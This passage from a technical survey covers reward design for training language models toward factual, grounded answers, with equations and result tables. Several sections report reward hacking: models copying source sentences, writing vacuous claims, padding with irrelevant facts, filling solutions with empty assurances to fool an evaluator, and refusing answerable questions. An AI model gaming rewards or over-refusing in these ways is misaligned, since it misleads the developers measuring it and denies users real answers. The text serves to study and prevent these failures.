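| 1.7B | 17.7 → 39.1 → 40.1 | 50.7 → 53.5 → 56.0 | 67.7 → 63.6 → 74.6 | 68.2 → 64.8 → 74.1 |
| 4B | 49.1 → 53.8 → 55.2 | 69.5 → 70.2 → 72.3 | 77.3 → 77.7 → 78.7 | 74.3 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| 8B | 53.2 → 60.2 → 63.5 | 69.7 → 73.5 → 73.9 | 78.3 → 76.1 → 79.1 | 78.4 → 77.5 → 79.8 |

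When trained with the answer reward alone, the smallest model more than doubled its score on questions that span several passages, but its reasoning became less faithful. The 8B model showed the same pattern more weakly, and the 4B model didn't show it. Adding the step reward improved every score in the table, though only the smallest model gained much faithfulness.

The faithfulness scores are not fully independent of the training, because the same Qwen judge and another Gemma model had helped label the data used to train the checker. But the task scores, which are based on known answers, improved too, possibly because rewarding sound steps gives the model more guidance than a single score at the end, especially when it rarely answers correctly.

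### Rewards from a question in plain words

Training a special checker takes labelled data. Rentschler and Roberts avoid this by asking a language model, the evaluator, a general question about each answer, such as whether the context supports it regardless of whether it seems factually correct. They call their method reinforcement learning from meta-evaluation, or RLME. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "yes". A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives −2.30. With several questions or evaluators, the reward is a weighted sum:

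r = Σ_j v_j Σ_k w_k log p_jk

Here p_jk is the probability that evaluator j assigns to the desired reply to question k, and v and w are weights the developer sets. The evaluator can be the model being trained.

In the reading-comprehension experiment, Rentschler and Roberts added the question about contextual support to the reward for correct answers, with the model evaluating itself. Accuracy on the 300 FaithEval questions rose further, from 61.8% to 70.4%, although none of the training questions came from FaithEval. On new questions from the eight training datasets, accuracy fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. Most of the loss came from DROP, whose answers often require counting or arithmetic. Accuracy there fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. Perhaps the model tended not to rate an answer as supported when the passage didn't contain it word for word.

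The wording of the grading question affects what a model learns. In a mathematics experiment, the training prompts included the true answer, and the test prompts included a random wrong one. Models rewarded for correctness learned to argue for whatever answer they were given. A model graded on whether its solution led logically from the problem to the answer mostly ignored the wrong answers and solved over 80% of the problems.

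RLME also breaks down if training runs too long. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy passed 90% and later collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, and the evaluator accepted them. Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators didn't prevent the collapse, but showing the evaluator the true answer in 1% of cases largely prevented it. A small set of trusted answers may therefore be a useful safeguard even when most of the training data has none.

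### When the model does its own searching

In the methods so far, the developer chooses the documents. A search agent instead writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Search-R1, a well-known open system, learned to do this from a reward for correct final answers. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, checked three links in its written reasoning:

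- whether each query follows from the thought before it
- whether each thought makes proper use of the passages just retrieved
- whether the final answer follows from the last thought

The second link was the weakest. On questions that need several facts, a judge found that only 56% of Search-R1's thoughts made proper use of the passages. Most of its queries did follow from its thoughts, so Xu and colleagues left the first link out of their reward. Their method, VERITAS, uses

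R = 1.0 × correct answer + 0.05 × use of passages + 0.02 × support for the answer

The small weights keep a well-reasoned wrong answer from scoring as high as a correct one, so the extra terms mainly distinguish between answers that are equally correct. When Xu and colleagues raised these weights above 0.05, performance fell.

Using a large commercial model to judge every thought would be too slow and expensive. Xu and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and used most of them to train a 14-billion-parameter open model as the judge. On 100 examples that one of the researchers labelled, the small judge matched the human labels 91% of the time, compared with 85% for Claude.

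They also delay the extra rewards. For the first pass through the training data, only correct answers count. The other weights then rise gradually over the next half pass. The table shows averages over seven sets of questions for different rewards, with "support for the answer" meaning that the answer's words appear in the last thought:

| Reward | Correct answers | Use of passages | Support for the answer |
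|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Correct answer and output format | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| Correct answer and use of passages, delayed | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Correct answer and use of passages, from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% | Not reported |

Starting the extra reward immediately made the reasoning more faithful but lost most of the gain in accuracy. Xu and colleagues think the early reward stopped the model from exploring different ways to search. The delayed version gained 1.6 points in accuracy, and three repeated runs gave similar results. The 9-point gain in the use of passages is less certain, because the small judge that supplied the reward also did the scoring. Including the third term didn't improve the overall results.

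The format reward slightly raised accuracy but had an unexpected side effect. The model often issued its next query without discussing the results of the last one. It tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns, then gave an answer that appeared nowhere in its reasoning.

The medical model in *MedAgent-R1* must answer questions and write a summary of the evidence in which every claim cites a retrieved passage. When training rewarded only correct answers, the share of claims that had no citation, or one that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model was answering from memory and then attaching passages that didn't back up its explanation. An overall quality rating rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 during the same training, so that rating alone would not have revealed the problem.

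Chen and colleagues responded with a gate that gives credit for a correct answer only if every claim in the summary has support:

R = r_acc × 1[r_faith > 0] + 0.5 × r_faith + 0.2 × r_valid + 0.1 × r_concise

An entailment classifier estimates the probability that a claim's cited passages support it. If every claim scores above 0.7, r_faith is the average of these probabilities. Otherwise, r_faith is −0.5 and the gate closes. The last two terms address the model's control over its own evidence. The model could retrieve irrelevant passages, so r_valid is the share of searches that return something relevant to the query. It could also keep retrieving passages until one happens to support each claim, so r_concise subtracts a little for every search, down to −1 at eight searches.

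Suppose the model makes four searches, all with relevant results, and each supported claim has a probability of 0.9:

| Final answer | Claims in the summary | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | All supported | 1.60 |
| Wrong | All supported | 0.60 |
| Correct | One unsupported | −0.10 |

A wrong answer with a supported explanation therefore receives a higher reward than a correct answer with one bad claim. The gated model still answered 75.1% of the medical questions correctly, about the same as with the simpler reward. Only 4.7% of its claims lacked support, compared with 12.8% for a model trained without the gate but with the other reward terms. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, rather than the classifier used in training. Two physicians who reviewed 300 claims found a similarly large gap between the gated model and the one trained on correct answers alone.

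The gated model gives more trustworthy explanations than the model trained only on correct answers, but it also relies much more on the documents it retrieves and is less accurate when the search fails. When Chen and colleagues replaced the documents with irrelevant ones, the gated model's accuracy fell by almost 17 points, to 58.5%, while the other model still scored 69.4%.

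## Reinforcement learning when only the checker sees the documents

Models have to answer many questions from memory, without documents or search results. Closed-book training prepares a model for such questions by rewarding answers that agree with the checker's documents, so those documents influence the model only through a number. If the correct year is 1931 and the model gets a reward of 0 for answering "1934", that answer becomes less probable, but the reward doesn't indicate the right year. To learn it, the model has to write "1931" at some point and earn a higher reward.

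An early method of this kind is reinforcement learning for hallucination (RLFH), which Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. The model acts as its own checker. It splits its answer into statements, compares each with Wikipedia passages, and labels it correct, wrong or vague (meaning the passages don't settle the matter). Hedged statements get separate labels. The model also rates how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5.

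Correct statements earn a positive reward, and false or unverifiable ones a negative reward. A second reward, for informative sentences, keeps the model from scoring well by refusing most questions or writing very little. Each reward applies at a particular point in the answer, so the model can learn which statement was wrong. The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward.

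Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 questions. The share of correct facts in its biographies, a task not in the training data, rose from 48.7% to 55.8%, but it also refused more requests, writing 79% of the biographies instead of 84%. Averaged over three tests, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 68.6%, compared with 64.7% when training used a single reward for the whole answer. Average accuracy was higher when Llama checked its own work than with any of the fixed checkers tried, though Wen and colleagues warn that a model could learn to approve its own errors.

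### Precision, detail and relevance

If the reward is simply the share of claims that have support, a model can get full marks by making one safe claim. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, designed a reward with three parts to avoid this. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, it is

R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × 1[the answer beats a reference answer]

The first part of the reward is precision with 1 added to the denominator, the second rewards detail, and the third adds μ if a language model rates the answer above one written by the original model. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

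Take an answer with a single, correct claim and another with 45 correct claims out of 50. With λ at 0.1 and the third part left out, they score as follows:

| Answer | Plain precision | F ÷ (T + 1) | 0.1 × log(1 + F) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 correct | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 45 of 50 correct | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.27 |

The first answer scores higher on plain precision, but the second scores much higher under the new reward. This would be true even without the detail term, because the extra 1 in the denominator halves the score of an answer with one claim but hardly affects an answer with fifty.

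The formula also determines the chance of being supported that a claim needs for adding it to raise the expected reward. After 45 correct claims out of 50, the next claim needs more than about a 79% chance, or 88% with λ at 0. After one correct claim out of one, the threshold is only 45% with λ at 0.1, so a model can raise its expected reward by adding a claim that is more likely wrong than right.

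Neither of the first two parts depends on the question. In an early experiment, someone asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes. The comparison with a reference answer is meant to prevent this.

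Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B on its own most accurate answers to 3,000 questions. They then ran either DPO or GRPO on another 4,000. The table averages six tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

| Training | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
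| None | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | – | – | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | – | – | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In the main result, the version with λ at 0 and μ at 0.1, which has no separate detail term, reduced the hallucination rate from 55.0% to 31.9% of claims and produced 23% more supported claims per answer. Even when the reward measured only precision, answers contained more supported claims than before, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator.

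Irrelevance was the bigger problem. The version with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate, because the model had padded its answers with true but general statements. Adding the comparison with a reference answer fixed this and reduced precision only slightly. With λ at 0.1, the model gave 88% more supported claims than the original model, but it padded its answers again and its win rate fell back below 50%.

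These measurements are all automatic. VeriScore, which splits answers into claims and checks them against search results, supplied both the training reward and the test scores. It ran on different models in training and testing, which reduces the risk that the gains reflect one checker's quirks but doesn't rule it out.

### A reward only for answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a simpler reward, the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). The reward is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The training questions come from real conversations with chatbots, and the researchers save up to ten web pages for each question in advance. Keyword search then picks the eight most relevant passages for each answer, and the checker, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with them.

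They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and compared it with models trained in four other ways. SFT used the answer with the highest VeriScore precision out of eight, and DPO used the two answers furthest apart in precision, provided their lengths were similar. The other two used reinforcement learning, one with VeriScore as the reward and one with a language model's general quality rating.

In the table, long-form errors are the share of claims that the evidence doesn't support, averaged over biographies and a second set of questions. Short-form errors are the share of short questions that the model answers wrongly when it is allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval uses a language model to estimate which answers to everyday requests people would prefer.

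| Training of Qwen3-8B | Long-form errors | Short-form errors | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, general rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

SFT barely helped, and DPO helped only modestly. The general rating made long answers less accurate. VeriScore came close to Binary RAR on long answers, but it lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, compared with 0.8 for Binary RAR. Scores on mathematics and programming hardly changed under any of the rewards.

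The VeriScore model had learned to write bland, high-level statements and true but irrelevant ones, as happened at Meta when the reward had no relevance term. Chen, Asai and colleagues don't describe a relevance term in their VeriScore reward, so the comparison may not show how Binary RAR would fare against Meta's full version.

They also tested which features of the reward mattered. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5 still lowered answer quality. Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction also lowered it, because the model could raise that share by adding irrelevant true statements. When the checker rated whole answers from 0 to 10, the model exploited the checker's preference for certain styles. Binary RAR gives no partial credit for padding, because an answer with one detected error still gets 0 after the model adds ten true statements.

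Rewarding only error-free answers gives a sparse signal. If each claim independently has an 80% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims is free of errors only about 1% of the time. A group in which every answer fails gives GRPO no training signal. For the same reason, Chen, Asai and colleagues didn't use Binary RAR to build SFT or DPO data. For many questions, the sampled answers all passed or all failed.

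### Why the model abstains, and why it can become too brief

"I don't know" contradicts no document, so it earns a reward of 1 under Binary RAR, the same as a correct answer. A guess with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.9 on average. The reward alone therefore would not discourage a model from abstaining on every question, so the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, has to discourage it.

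With rewards of 0 and 1 and a β of 0.001, the ideal policy under this penalty gives practically no probability to answers with a detected error and keeps the others in their original proportions. Assuming a perfect checker, questions about a famous museum and an obscure one might then change like this:

| Question | Stage | Right year | Wrong year | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous museum | Before | 90% | 8% | 2% |
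| Famous museum | Ideal policy | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Obscure museum | Before | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Obscure museum | Ideal policy | 17% | 0% | 83% |

The model keeps answering the question it usually gets right and mostly abstains on the other, although nobody has labelled either question as known or unknown. This works only if the starting model sometimes answers "I don't know", as Qwen3 does when the prompt includes that option. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, a guess never scores lower than abstaining. The first two parts of Meta's reward have the same effect, since an answer with no claims gets 0 from both.

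On PopQA, a set of short questions, many about obscure subjects, the trained Qwen3-8B abstained 55.2% of the time. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When it attempted an answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3%. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it abstained 27.5% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

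But the same process can favour very short answers. Suppose the model writes a 20-claim answer 95% of the time and a three-claim answer 5% of the time, and each claim has an 80% chance of being right. Then 1.2% of the long answers and 51% of the short ones are free of errors. If training removes every answer with an error, 70% of the remaining answers are short. This is probably why Chen, Asai and colleagues saw answers become so brief with β at 0.001, though not at 0.003.

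In theory, both values are far too small to change the ideal policy much. The heavier penalty probably helped by slowing the model's progress towards that policy. Chen, Asai and colleagues report using 0.001 for their main 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B one. They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so early stopping may have protected the 8B model as much as the penalty did.

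### New knowledge or better selection

After training, Qwen3-8B made an average of 13.6 claims per biography, down from 30.0, while the average number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. It therefore made about 16 fewer wrong claims per biography. The model seems to have become better at leaving out claims it would have gotten wrong, without learning more facts about the people it described.

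The results on short questions support this. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy went from 20.2% before training to 20.6% after on PopQA, and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. Training had neither removed the answers the model withheld nor added new ones.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at recalling facts it already holds. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models on short questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. They checked responses against known answers instead of retrieved documents. They also removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training, so the models couldn't improve by memorizing training answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions still rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, and the average relative gain across three models and three tests was about 27%.

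To find out where the new correct answers came from, Yang and colleagues sampled many answers to each question before and after training. With one or two attempts, the trained models found as many correct answers as the originals did with 16 or 32. By 256 attempts each, the gap had narrowed considerably. Training had mostly made rare correct answers more common. Of the questions the original model got wrong, the trained model got about 52% right when the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the original's 128 samples, and 6% to 13% right when it had appeared in none.

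Those last cases don't prove that the models gained new facts, since an answer can be too rare to show up in 128 samples. Training only on questions with no correct answer in 128 samples still produced 83% of the full gain, because right answers occasionally turned up during training and were reinforced. But none of the three models improved much on SimpleQA, where they started at 4% to 5% and so rarely produced a right answer to reinforce.

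The difference between the two studies probably comes from what they reward. Under Binary RAR, the model can avoid an error by deleting a doubtful claim, so it can improve without recalling anything better. Yang and colleagues gave no credit for not answering, so their models had to find the answer. In principle, closed-book training can also teach a new fact if the model happens to guess it and the checker marks it correct. But a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information per answer, so learning a document's contents this way is very slow, and ordinary training on the document is much more efficient.

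### Checklists, reasoning steps and knowledge states

A developer who wants a model to state what it already knows can find out before training what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* with a method called KLCF. They first sample eight answers to each question from the original model, split the answers into claims and check the claims against Wikipedia. They then remove duplicates and unimportant claims from the supported ones and use the rest as a checklist for the question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model to score truthfulness.

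During training, KLCF needs no retrieval. The reward combines three scores:

- recall, the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly
- precision, the share stated correctly among the items that the answer either states correctly or contradicts
- truthfulness, the average score that the small model gives to all the answer's claims

Suppose an answer gets six of ten checklist items right, contradicts two and leaves out two. Its recall is 0.6 (six of ten) and its precision is 0.75 (six of eight). Li and colleagues found it best to weight recall and precision at ¼ each and truthfulness at ½. If truthfulness is 0.8, the weighted sum is about 0.74. The full score also includes smaller terms for format, length and general quality.

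With these weights, the FActScore of Qwen2.5-14B's biographies rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. On a separate set of questions based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.55 and recall from 0.66 to 0.68. With the truthfulness score alone, FActScore reached 69.6%, but recall on the Wikipedia questions fell to 0.37 because the model had become too cautious. With the checklist alone, recall was 0.68 but FActScore was only 48.8%.

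After 20 hours of preparation, calculating the reward took about 2 seconds per answer, compared with nearly 11 for FActScore or VeriScore. Li and colleagues deliberately don't try to teach the model new facts. The checklist can include only facts that the original model stated in at least one of its eight answers, even if Wikipedia contains others.

The rewards so far apply only to the final answer, but models trained to reason at length also make factual errors in their reasoning. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got wrong and its non-reasoning counterpart got right. Most of the errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. Their method, FSPO, scores each sentence of the reasoning 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus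 1 if the final answer is correct.

FSPO also changes how GRPO assigns credit within an answer. If an answer has an advantage of +1.4 but one sentence contradicts the evidence, the tokens in that sentence get −1.4 instead, so a correct final answer no longer reinforces a false reasoning step. If the answer's advantage is negative, the tokens in a supported sentence get a positive advantage.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 65.2% to 89.5%. FSPO also did better than GRPO when GRPO used the same combined reward but left the advantages unchanged.

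Checking every sentence with a language model takes a lot of compute. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) proposes CorVer, a signal that takes less. A small model extracts pairs of names from each sentence, and an index counts how often the two appear together in a large body of text. For "The museum is in Leeds", CorVer would count how often the museum's name and "Leeds" occur together. This is very fast, but it can't distinguish "The museum is in Leeds" from "The museum moved out of Leeds".

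In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the model a description of its own knowledge. For each training question, they sample six answers from the model. If any of them is correct, they count the model as having the knowledge, and if all six have the same meaning, they count it as answering consistently. They then state the resulting category in words in the prompt. After training, a separate model predicts the category from the question.

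The reward is a score between −2 and +2 for the category, plus 1 if the answer is correct. As the formula is written, the category score depends only on the question, so it can't favor one answer to that question over another. This may be why reinforcement learning added little. On questions that Llama 3 8B was judged to know, average accuracy was 61.5% after ordinary SFT, 72.3% after SFT with the categories in the prompt, and 73.8% after reinforcement learning. Documents are used only afterwards, when another model corrects the answer using Wikipedia passages, which raised the average to 74.3%.

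### An independent comparison

Most of these results come from the researchers who designed the methods. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (October 2026) independently tested five methods, including Meta's reward and FAITH. They first tried to repeat each published experiment, then applied every method to Llama 3.1 8B and used the same tests for all. None of the five substantially improved on the untrained model.

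With Meta's reward, precision on biographies was 34.2%, compared with 35.1% before training. A score that combined precision and recall and counted only relevant claims rose from 0.325 to 0.342, a small but statistically significant gain. These results are weak evidence against the method because Amatya and colleagues used only a tenth of the published amount of training, updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and trained each method only once.

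The comparison still shows a weakness in the reward, which rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. The relevance term was too small to offset this. About 36% of the biographies from the model trained with this reward contained such claims. Other models padded their biographies about as often, so the reward may have failed to remove the padding rather than caused it.

FAITH's problem was instead that the trained model's answers were too short. The SFT examples are answers of a few words, and the correctness test accepts any answer contained in the known one, so both favour short answers. When asked for a biography, the model typically replied with a word or a short phrase, and its answers contained 0.4 supported claims on average. It had the highest precision of all the models and by far the lowest recall.

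KnowRL, another of the five, handles abstention more explicitly than Binary RAR does. Its reward is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing beats declining only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Training was still unstable. When Amatya and colleagues skipped the initial SFT stage or used the learning rate in the released code, the model ended up refusing to answer.

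The comparison didn't include RLFH, Binary RAR or KLCF, so their gains haven't yet been tested the same way. The measured gains will also depend on which documents the checker uses. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote full answers, and their ranking changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. A closed-book reward based on those articles alone would therefore have penalized many claims that a reward based on web search would have accepted.

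## How models exploit a reward for supported sentences

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without learning the behaviour it was meant to teach. Closed-book rewards are prone to it because short or irrelevant answers can score well. When the documents are in the prompt, the model can score well more easily by copying sentences from them. For example, if a visitor asks whether the museum is worth a trip and the model repeats two lines of the leaflet word for word, the leaflet supports both lines even if they don't answer the question.

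*Copying Is Not Grounding*, by Pham and colleagues, examines in detail how models exploit the sentence-level reward described earlier, which is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the passages.

### Why copying raises the reward

To measure copying, software marks every word of an answer that belongs to a run of five or more words also found in the passages. The copy share is the fraction of words marked. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words are marked. Otherwise it counts as "authored", meaning the model wrote it itself.

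Take an answer with n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of the authored ones. The reward is the number of accepted sentences divided by n:

R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) ÷ n

If ρ = n_c ÷ n is the share of sentences that are copied, this becomes

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

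Suppose the checker accepts 80% of the sentences the model writes itself and 95% of those it copies. When 40% of the sentences are copied, the reward is 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86. When 80% are copied, the reward is 0.92, although the model's own sentences are as unreliable as before. Even a difference of 0.06 can matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the answers in a group are otherwise equally good, copying alone can determine which of them become more probable.

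The argument depends on s_c being higher than s_a, and it nearly always is. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from four untrained models. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need a few sentences to answer, the checker rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones. Across all the models and question sets, it rejected authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones.

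The checker's leniency can't explain the whole gap, because human annotators also found one. In RAGTruth, they marked errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. Copied sentences are therefore more faithful, but their reliability comes from whoever wrote the passage, so they give no evidence that the model can restate the passage correctly.

### The same bias in summarization

Summarization researchers met this problem years earlier. *FEQA* (2020) observed that summarizers that copy whole sentences from an article are largely faithful, and that errors become more common as summaries depart from the article's wording. A method could therefore raise a summarizer's faithfulness score just by making it copy more.

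Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested whether published methods improved faithfulness by more than copying alone would. They sorted training examples by how many of the summary's words appear in the article, then trained a separate model on each quarter, with nothing added to improve faithfulness. On Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, the model that copied least took 50% of its words from the article, and human judges rated its summaries faithful 72% of the time. The figures for the model that copied most were 87% and 89%. The four models' results form a curve showing how much faithfulness to expect from copying alone, and Ladhak and colleagues credit a method only with faithfulness above that curve.

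Two existing methods raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2% and 86.3%, but they also increased copying. Linear interpolation between the points of the curve gives about 87.8% and 87.5% at the same levels of copying, so neither method did better than copying more. Ladhak and colleagues then built a selector that takes the four models' summaries that a checker rates as faithful and picks the one with the most original wording. It reached 84.2%, compared with about 81.7% on the curve at the same level of copying, so some improvement without extra copying is possible.

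Reinforcement learning led to a different shortcut. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. An entailment classifier estimated the probability that the article implies the summary, and the reward combined the logarithm of that probability with a KL penalty. With a light penalty, the share of an 11-billion-parameter model's summaries that the classifier accepted rose from 64% to 95%. Human raters were stricter, but the share they judged fully supported by the article also rose, from 27% to 57%. They also rated the summaries as better at covering the main point.

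This model copied only slightly more than before, but its summaries shrank from about 22 words to 18 because it learned to leave out details that might be wrong. Roit and colleagues took a more heavily penalized version and examined 60 of its summaries whose verdict had changed during training. In 27, the model had dropped a detail such as a place or a time, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida". The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the reference ones.

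A one-sentence summary that omits one detail may still be good, and the raters thought so. A model has much more opportunity to exploit the reward when it writes long answers to questions.

### What the model learns from the reward

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. In the table below, exact match is the share of the known short answers to ASQA's questions that appear in the model's text. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it even when given only the question, without the passages. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The vacuous share is the proportion of accepted authored sentences that are vacuous.

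| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

Plain GRPO produced a nearly perfect reward but much worse answers. The model copied almost three quarters of its words, and 81% of its answers contained no sentence it had written itself. An answer of 14 words is usually one sentence, and one-sentence answers are the easiest to get entirely right. The model gave far fewer of the known answers than before training.

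Llama 3.1 8B learned an even simpler way to exploit the reward. Its most frequent sentences after training were "A film was made." and "A song was released." It scored 99.8 on the reward and 0.5 on exact match. Its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, which a developer who watched only that measure might have taken for progress. *Core* (2024) had already shown that obvious and repetitive claims inflate scores for factual precision, and had warned about training models against such scores.

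DPO has the same weakness. Pham and colleagues ranked pairs of answers by the reward, and the trained model copied more. When they used only pairs whose two answers had nearly equal copy shares, the model's copy share still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. This is probably because the checker gives higher scores to authored sentences that stay close to the wording of the passages, so training on the chosen answers moves the model toward that wording.

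### Why penalties move the problem elsewhere

Both penalties in the table stopped the model from copying more, but the model then used other shortcuts. With the KL penalty, it refused more than twice as often, and its answers became shorter and less informative. With a penalty on copying, it refused to answer almost two thirds of the questions.

A KL penalty can't remove the incentive because the ideal policy, under the formula given earlier, favours answers with a high reward, however they earned it. Suppose a model refuses 6% of the time, and the checker accepts the refusal, for a reward of 1. Otherwise the model writes four sentences and the checker accepts three, for a reward of 0.75. With β at 0.04, the value Pham and colleagues used, the ideal policy refuses 97% of the time. With β at 0.4, it refuses only 11% of the time, but a penalty that heavy also prevents most of the improvement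 the training was meant to produce. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, and Pham and colleagues tested no value of β above 0.04, so a somewhat heavier penalty might still have given a tolerable compromise.

The copy penalty subtracts λ times the copy share from the reward. Pham and colleagues set λ to the gap s_c − s_a in the model's own answers, 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B, so that on average copying a sentence brings no more reward than writing one. The penalty does not lower the reward for other safe sentences, such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question", which copies nothing. The checker must accept most such sentences, since the reward stayed at 92.0 while the model refused 64.5% of the questions. Asked what Linux is and why it is popular, the model gave this refusal although one of its passages was an article called "What is Linux?". Across all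 models and question sets, 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty were to questions that the passages at least partly answered.

GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives a copied sentence the same advantage as the rest of its answer. Excluding answers with zero advantage, Pham and colleagues found that GRPO would reinforce 75.5% of the sentences that the model wrote itself with real support from the passages, 72.0% of the copied sentences and 58.8% of the vacuous ones. It therefore only weakly favors the sentences a developer wants over those the developer is trying to avoid.

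### Authored-Sentence Credit

The remedy Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores sentences instead of answers. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- Less than half of it is copied.
- The checker doesn't accept it from the question alone.
- The checker accepts it from the passages.

The credit for a sentence that passes all three depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

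r = 1 − ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

A sentence's credit is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 1. A sentence with p at 0.6 gets about 0.26 and one with p at 0.9 gets about 0.85, so the model gains by writing sentences to which the checker assigns a high p. A sentence that fails any test gets 0. ASC then subtracts the mean credit of all the sentences in all the answers to the question from each sentence's credit, and divides the result by the standard deviation of those credits. This gives the sentence's advantage, which is applied to each of its words.

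Suppose the leaflet reads, "The museum opened in 1931 in a former customs house. It closes on Mondays and admits children free." A visitor asks what visitors should know about the museum, and the model writes two answers of three sentences each. To keep the numbers simple, let p be 1 for every sentence that the leaflet supports:

| Answer | Sentence | Credit | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
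| A | "The museum opened in 1931 in a former customs house." | 0 (copied) | +1 | −1 |
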